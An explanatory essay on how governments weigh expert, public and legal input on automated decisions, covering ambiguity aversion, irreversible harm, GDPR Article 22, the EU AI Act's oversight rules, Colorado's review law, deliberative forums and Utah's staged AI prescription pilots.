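A government can't simply follow the experts if they disagree. If half of them think sign-off prevents no errors and the other half think it prevents four per 1,000 decisions, the average is two. That is exactly the break-even point for requiring sign-off, so one more expert on either side would decide the matter, and a minister could determine the result by choosing the panel. This is a real risk with AI, because safety researchers and other experts differ so much over whether people will always be able to turn a system off.

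Gsottbauer and van den Bergh, in *Environmental Policy Theory*, list disagreement among experts as one source of ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown. Most people dislike ambiguity, as a well-known puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg shows. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 for drawing a red ball than a black one, which makes sense if they think there are fewer than 30 black balls. But most would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not black", which makes sense only if they think there are more than 30.

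Economists disagree about whether a government should share this dislike of ambiguity. Some consider it no less rational than acting on a best guess. Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman think a government should not share it, because the two choices contradict each other, but they see one possible use for it in complex decisions. Officials tend to underestimate the total risk in these decisions because they ignore many of the individual risks and assume that nothing bad will happen, and a dislike of ambiguity might partly correct for this.

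An agency can avoid the argument over whose judgement should count if its mistakes are easy to reverse. For six months, it could require a person to sign off on a random half of its refusals, count the errors in both halves, and correct those it finds.

### Harm that nobody can undo

A trial like that is no use if the first failure is a catastrophe. The following figures are constructed. An AI system would bring benefits of £100 million a year for ten years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a flaw which would do £5 billion of damage. If the government starts using it now, the expected gain is:

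£1,000 million − 0.1 × £5,000 million = £500 million

If it first spends a year on tests that would reveal any flaw, it loses a year's benefits but never uses a faulty system:

0.9 × £900 million = £810 million

Waiting is better, although using the system immediately also passes a cost-benefit test. If the harm is reversible, however, starting now is better. Suppose the flaw appeared in the first year, after £50 million of damage, and the government could then switch the system off. Starting now would be worth 0.9 × £1,000 million + 0.1 × £50 million, or £905 million, which is more than waiting is worth.

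It is hard to say whose estimate of the 10 per cent to use. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), an American legal study of dangerous experiments, argues that officials, politicians and citizens are all bad at judging small chances of disaster. People who have never experienced an unlikely event may decide it doesn't deserve their attention. Politicians serve limited terms, so they will probably have left office before a disaster happens. If an agency underestimates such a danger, public pressure may never correct it. This is the opposite of Happyville, where the public is too frightened.

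One response is to make the developer show that a system is safe before it gets authority over anything irreversible. Sunstein objects to strict precaution because refusing a technology carries risks too, since patients can die waiting for a drug. The constructed figures support both sides up to a point. Waiting would still be worth £540 million if the tests took four years, slightly more than starting now, but only £450 million if they took five.

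### When a minority bears most of the risk

Everyone in Happyville drinks the same water, but most people who vote on benefits software will never have a claim refused by it. Dong and colleagues found that people who don't claim benefits misjudge what claimants want.

Measuring benefits by what people would pay can make this worse. If Happyville's contaminant were deadly but reached only 50 poor households, and each could afford $100 a year, the measured benefit of removing it would be $5,000 a year, so the populist Director would refuse to remove it.

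Governments can adjust for this by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. In the sign-off example, taxpayers share the £2 cost, while one claimant bears the whole £1,000 loss from an error. If the government counts a pound lost by a household with no savings as £2.50, preventing one error per 1,000 decisions is worth £2.50 per decision. Sign-off is then worth more than it costs on the experts' estimate, even if accountability is worth nothing. Experts can't derive the right weight from data, and a poll of taxpayers would be an odd way to choose it.

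Claimants could instead have a veto over the software, but some would then lose the faster decisions they want. The agency could also let each claimant choose between the software and an official. John Stuart Mill would probably have preferred this option, because he thought that a person's own good never justified coercing her.

Manski and Sheshinski show that the average success of each option may reveal very little about how such a choice would turn out. Suppose that the software would give a good outcome to 60 per cent of claimants and an official would give one to 50 per cent. If claimants all chose the option that was better for them, as many as 100 per cent could get a good outcome. If they all chose the worse one, the share could be as low as 10 per cent:

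0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1

If the two options had success rates of 95 and 90 per cent, at least 85 per cent of claimants would do well even if they chose as badly as possible. So the agency would risk much less if it waited until both options worked well before offering the choice. Until then, it could offer the choice to a few hundred claimants and see how they got on.

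## How do laws and public forums take these views into account?

Some benefit claimants in the European Union already have a legal right to a human decision. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This covers the refusal of a benefit, for example, but not a film recommendation.

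Under the article's three exceptions, an organisation can let software decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Someone who has signed a contract or consented can still ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. If a law authorises the software, that law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A benefits agency would normally rely on such a law, so a claimant's protection depends largely on the safeguards their national parliament wrote into it.

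In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a public agency to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official click "approve". The case involved the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, which only supplied a score, while a lender decided whether to grant the loan. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an official who approves whatever the software recommends probably doesn't count as the one deciding.

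Article 22 descends from a 1995 EU directive that long predates today's AI. When the European Commission drafted that directive, it worried that officials would give too much weight to a computer's apparently objective answer. The rule therefore reflects the concerns of lawyers and officials more than any survey of the public.

The Commission now wants to loosen this rule. One proposed change would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), disagreement delayed a vote due on 29 June 2026, and the bill still had to go through the legislative process. The 2018 wording applies until the bill passes.

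### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires anyone who makes a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also says they should stay aware that they may be tempted to rely on the system too much, although the experiments on overseers suggest that awareness alone won't make them catch its mistakes.

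The high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, policing, the courts and deciding who gets public benefits. The Act exempts systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or do preparatory work for a human assessment, unless they profile people.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though this requirement can be waived for some police and border work. An AI system that immediately refuses benefits claims could therefore satisfy Article 14 if trained staff could monitor it and reverse its refusals, but Article 22 might still forbid it.

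The AI Act also excludes software that only follows rules written by people. If a European agency used New Zealand's program for suspending benefits, the Act probably would not cover it, but Article 22 would, because that article applies to any kind of automated processing.

The Article 14 duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above. For AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were meant to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. That is a reasonable concern, but the delay means that in December 2026 nobody yet has to provide the oversight Article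 14 describes.

Members of the public had some say in the Act. The Commission's open consultation in 2020 received 1,215 responses, including 406 from individuals and 352 from companies and business associations. But Kieslich and colleagues point out that the final Act leaves risk assessment mainly to the companies themselves, and that European and German law don't require anyone to consult the public. As a result, the companies also largely decide how much risk is acceptable.

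### Colorado's right to a second look

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado will be able to ask for a human to review a decision against them if software contributed to it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) describes the new law, SB 26-189, which covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. The software need only "materially influence" the decision, so the law covers more than decisions made solely by machines. It can also cover simple rules-based programs.

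A company must tell people beforehand that it is using such software. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role in plain language. The person can then have incorrect data corrected and request "meaningful human review and reconsideration", according to the Colorado General Assembly's bill summary. This could suit the woman whose cousin lent her money, though the law doesn't stop the software from refusing her first.

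SB 26-189 replaced a stricter 2024 law before that law took effect. The old law would have required companies to assess a system's likely effects in advance and keep a risk management policy. The governor asked industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement, and they dropped these duties. Their proposal offered appeals only when "commercially reasonable", according to The Sum & Substance's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations*.

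Campaigners had used polls to defend the old law. *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law* cites a Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 Americans, in which overwhelming majorities wanted explanations of AI-driven hiring decisions and a right to correct the data. The new law keeps both but drops the checks made in advance, which applicants never see and might not think to ask for.

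The law may not last in this form. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law might override it.

### How a deliberative poll works

A poll on Colorado's law would mostly have asked people about something they had never read. A deliberative poll tries to find out what they would think if they had. It takes five steps:

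1. The organisers invite a random sample of the population.
2. Those who accept answer a survey before they have studied the issue.
3. They receive a briefing with arguments on each side.
4. They discuss the issue in small groups, which alternate with sessions where experts answer the groups' questions.
5. They answer the same survey again.

Opinions might change between the surveys for other reasons, such as an AI agent making the news. The organisers therefore survey a control group that doesn't deliberate, as Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* explains. (CDDRL is Stanford University's centre for research on democracy.) Suppose support for letting agents pay bills rises from 40 to 55 per cent among participants and from 41 to 46 per cent in the control group. The estimated effect of deliberation is:

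(55 − 40) − (46 − 41) = 10 percentage points

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method on Colorado's original law in October 2025. Its report, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, lists 202 participants from across the United States, with a control group of 273, and 52 from Colorado, with a control group of 67. Even with perfect random sampling, a percentage based on 52 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so only large differences would be detectable in the Colorado group. Seven months after the deliberation, the legislature replaced the law the participants had discussed.

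### 503 people discuss AI agents

The same lab held a forum on AI agents in November 2025, with 503 people from the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to Stanford CDDRL's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. In discussion, they were open to the riskier uses if agents came with safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action.

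Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) reports that people were "more open to agent autonomy" if they could give final approval. That wording overstates the autonomy they accepted, because an agent that waits for final approval may do all the work of arranging a payment but has no authority to make it. The participants accepted a more capable assistant in medicine and finance, but kept the decision for themselves.

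The result closely resembles the British polls, in which people let agents handle routine tasks but wanted to approve the important ones. That agreement makes it less likely that people want approval only because they haven't thought about agents. But neither summary gives the percentages before and after the discussions, so we can't tell how much the discussions changed participants' opinions, if at all. The summaries also combine two countries whose publics often feel differently about AI.

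### A citizens' jury that influenced official guidance

A citizens' assembly also brings a cross-section of the public together to study an issue, but it ends in recommendations instead of a second survey. Smaller versions are often called citizens' juries. In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, worked with health researchers in Manchester on two five-day juries with 36 members in total.

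The jurors had to choose between a more accurate AI system that couldn't explain its decisions and a less accurate one that could. They did this for four cases: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding whether an offender should enter a rehabilitation programme. They mostly chose accuracy in the two medical cases, but cared much more about explanations in recruitment and criminal justice.

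The regulator was then writing guidance with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. Its interim report drew on the juries and on meetings with industry to argue that the right explanation depends on the context. The final guidance, published in May 2020, tells organisations to consider the setting when they choose what to explain. The jurors' distinction therefore reached an official document, although the industry meetings may have led the regulator to the same conclusion. The guidance isn't law, and it is much harder to tell whether it led any employer to change its software.

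Timing probably helped. The regulator wanted an answer to a question it had to settle anyway, and the jurors gave theirs before the guidance was finished.

### What each method can reveal

| Method | Who takes part | What it reveals best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of the public, unprepared | First reactions | What people would think after hearing the evidence |
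| Deliberative forum | A sample of the public, after study and discussion | Informed judgement | How people who never study the issue will react |
| Public consultation | Whoever chooses to respond | Organised interests and practical problems | How common each view is |
| Expert panel | Specialists chosen by the organiser | Technical estimates | How much the people affected value each outcome |

An agency planning to automate refusals of claims could use a poll to find out whether to expect an outcry. A consultation might bring a letter from a charity explaining why claimants' bank accounts sometimes contain other people's money. An expert panel could estimate the error rate, and a public forum could consider how many errors would be acceptable in exchange for faster decisions.

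Problems arise when an agency uses a method to answer a question that calls for a different one. Consultations are especially easy to misread, because a thousand responses can look like public opinion. Colorado's attorney general has to write detailed rules for the new law, and the law firm Arnold & Porter advises companies with a lot at stake that they may benefit from taking part in the comment process. Someone who has just been denied a flat because of a scoring program is unlikely to get such advice, so an official who simply counted responses would give landlords' views far more weight than tenants'.

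Forums have a similar but milder weakness. Even if invitations are random, the people who give up a weekend to discuss AI agents aren't typical of those invited. Once participants have studied the subject, they also no longer resemble the public that has to live with the policy, so a government that follows their advice may still face voters who haven't read the briefing.

### Who writes the briefing?

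An organiser can steer a forum using only accurate material, for example by describing ten uses of AI agents and two accidents. To guard against this, Stanford had outsiders check the material for balance and accuracy. They included the American campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology and academics from two Indian institutions. Another reviewer, the Collective Intelligence Project, was less of an outsider. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* names it as an adviser to the group of companies that planned the forum.

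Reviewers who check the briefing may also have little influence over the forum's questions. The two guiding questions Meta lists are how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both are worded as if people will use agents. Anyone who wanted to discuss who pays when an agent empties a bank account would have had to raise the issue themselves.

The companies make or use agents, so they had an interest in the answers. A finding that people will accept agents in banking as long as they can press "approve" helps a firm sell such an agent. The finding could still be true, but in Yan's later experiment people readily approved actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Forum participants who read about those results might want stronger protection than an approval button.

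Organisers could test for steering by randomly giving half the small groups a briefing written by the companies and the other half one written by their critics. The difference between the two halves' final opinions would show how much the "informed judgement" depended on who wrote the briefing.

The remaining complaint is that sponsors can ignore the results. Meta calls the forum's results "feedback", which a company has no obligation to act on. If the results were binding, people who argue that power needs authorisation would object to the 503 unelected participants as much as to a panel of experts. A sponsor could instead promise in advance to answer each recommendation publicly, with reasons, before it launches the product, which would at least make it embarrassing to ignore an inconvenient result.

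### Utah's AI prescriptions

A trial can settle some disagreements without a forum. Under staged authority, a system gains powers gradually as somebody checks its record. Utah is trying this with software that renews prescriptions, under terms described in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

To renew a prescription through the AI made by Doctronic, a health technology company, a patient proves her identity, photographs her pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the AI finds that the renewal fits clinical guidelines, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. The AI could originally renew 192 medicines, from vitamins to antidepressants and blood thinners. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled drugs, and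 it must pass complicated cases to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

| Stage | Patients | When a doctor reviews the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the renewal reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A sample of 5 to 10 per cent each month |

At first, the AI acts only after approval. From the second stage, it can act on its own, but pharmacists can see which renewals came from it and refer any of them to a doctor. The agreement lasts 12 months, and either side can end it at any time.

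State and federal laws don't normally allow AI to refill prescriptions on its own. Utah waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's proposal stressed Utah's shortage of doctors and relied mainly on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the company's AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 per cent of cases. That is encouraging, but treating a new illness is a different task from noticing that an old prescription has become dangerous.

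Utah's medical licensing board wanted Doctronic's AI prescribing pilot "immediately suspended". Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes the board's complaint that medical professionals should review all such proposals before they begin. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), officials replied that doctors were still approving every renewal. The strongest public objection therefore came from experts in medicine, not AI. Doctronic plans to survey patients about their satisfaction only in the third stage of the pilot.

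### Is 91 per cent good enough?

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of those recommendations.

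Utah has set a much higher standard for Legion, another company that renews prescriptions with AI. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's system in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91 per cent agreement rate would not meet either threshold. But the State of Utah reported in slides that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. If doctors agree with each other only about nine times in ten, an ordinary doctor might not meet a 98 per cent threshold on the same cases.

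Agreement is also an imperfect measure, because a tired doctor who approves everything gives the software a perfect score. Doctronic's own doctors did the first reviews, so the state was right to start an independent evaluation. That evaluation would be more convincing if some reviewers made their own decision before seeing the AI's.

A system can also pass the first stage by luck. Legion's first threshold allows at most four disagreements with doctors in 250 cases. A system that doctors would agree with 97 per cent of the time in the long run has about a one in eight chance of passing it. That system would average 30 disagreements in 1,000 cases, so it would almost certainly fail the second threshold, which allows at most nine, but by then patients would already have received the prescriptions.

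Rare disasters could escape both stages. Even if none of the 1,250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 417, using the same formula as for deaths in driverless cars:

−ln(0.05) / 1,250 ≈ 0.0024

For a drug taken by a million people, that would be 2,400 serious injuries. Staged authority therefore works best where the worst likely mistake is modest or reversible.

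A system's record also applies only to the version of the software that was tested. Doctronic plans to train the AI further on clinical results, so the system in the third stage may differ from the one doctors checked in the first. After a large update, the system should go back a stage, just as a new drug formula needs new tests.

Utah has applied that principle to new powers, though not to updates. In October 2026, it announced more pilots and brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, 2026). One system can now issue first prescriptions for acne, but doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

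### Which disagreements can a trial settle?

A first stage like Utah's can measure how many errors human approval catches, provided it has enough cases and careful reviewers. That was the factual part of the dispute over an official's signature. The first stage could also change minds on either side, because people would see results from the actual system instead of imagining "AI".

A trial cannot show who should be held responsible for a mistake. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has criticised Doctronic's contract as unclear about the company's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient, according to TechTarget. Utah has since updated the terms to clarify liability, which it could have done before the first patient signed up. A patient who thinks no machine should prescribe medicine also has no reason to change her mind because of a 99 per cent trial result.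 In Utah she can ask for a doctor instead, but few benefit claimants could ask for a human decision-maker.

Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Lowering it from 98 to 95 per cent would speed up renewals for rural patients who have no doctor nearby, but it would also lead to more disputed prescriptions. Doctors can estimate both effects, though a deliberative forum would be better suited to weighing them, especially if it included people who take the medicines and met before the company knew its score.
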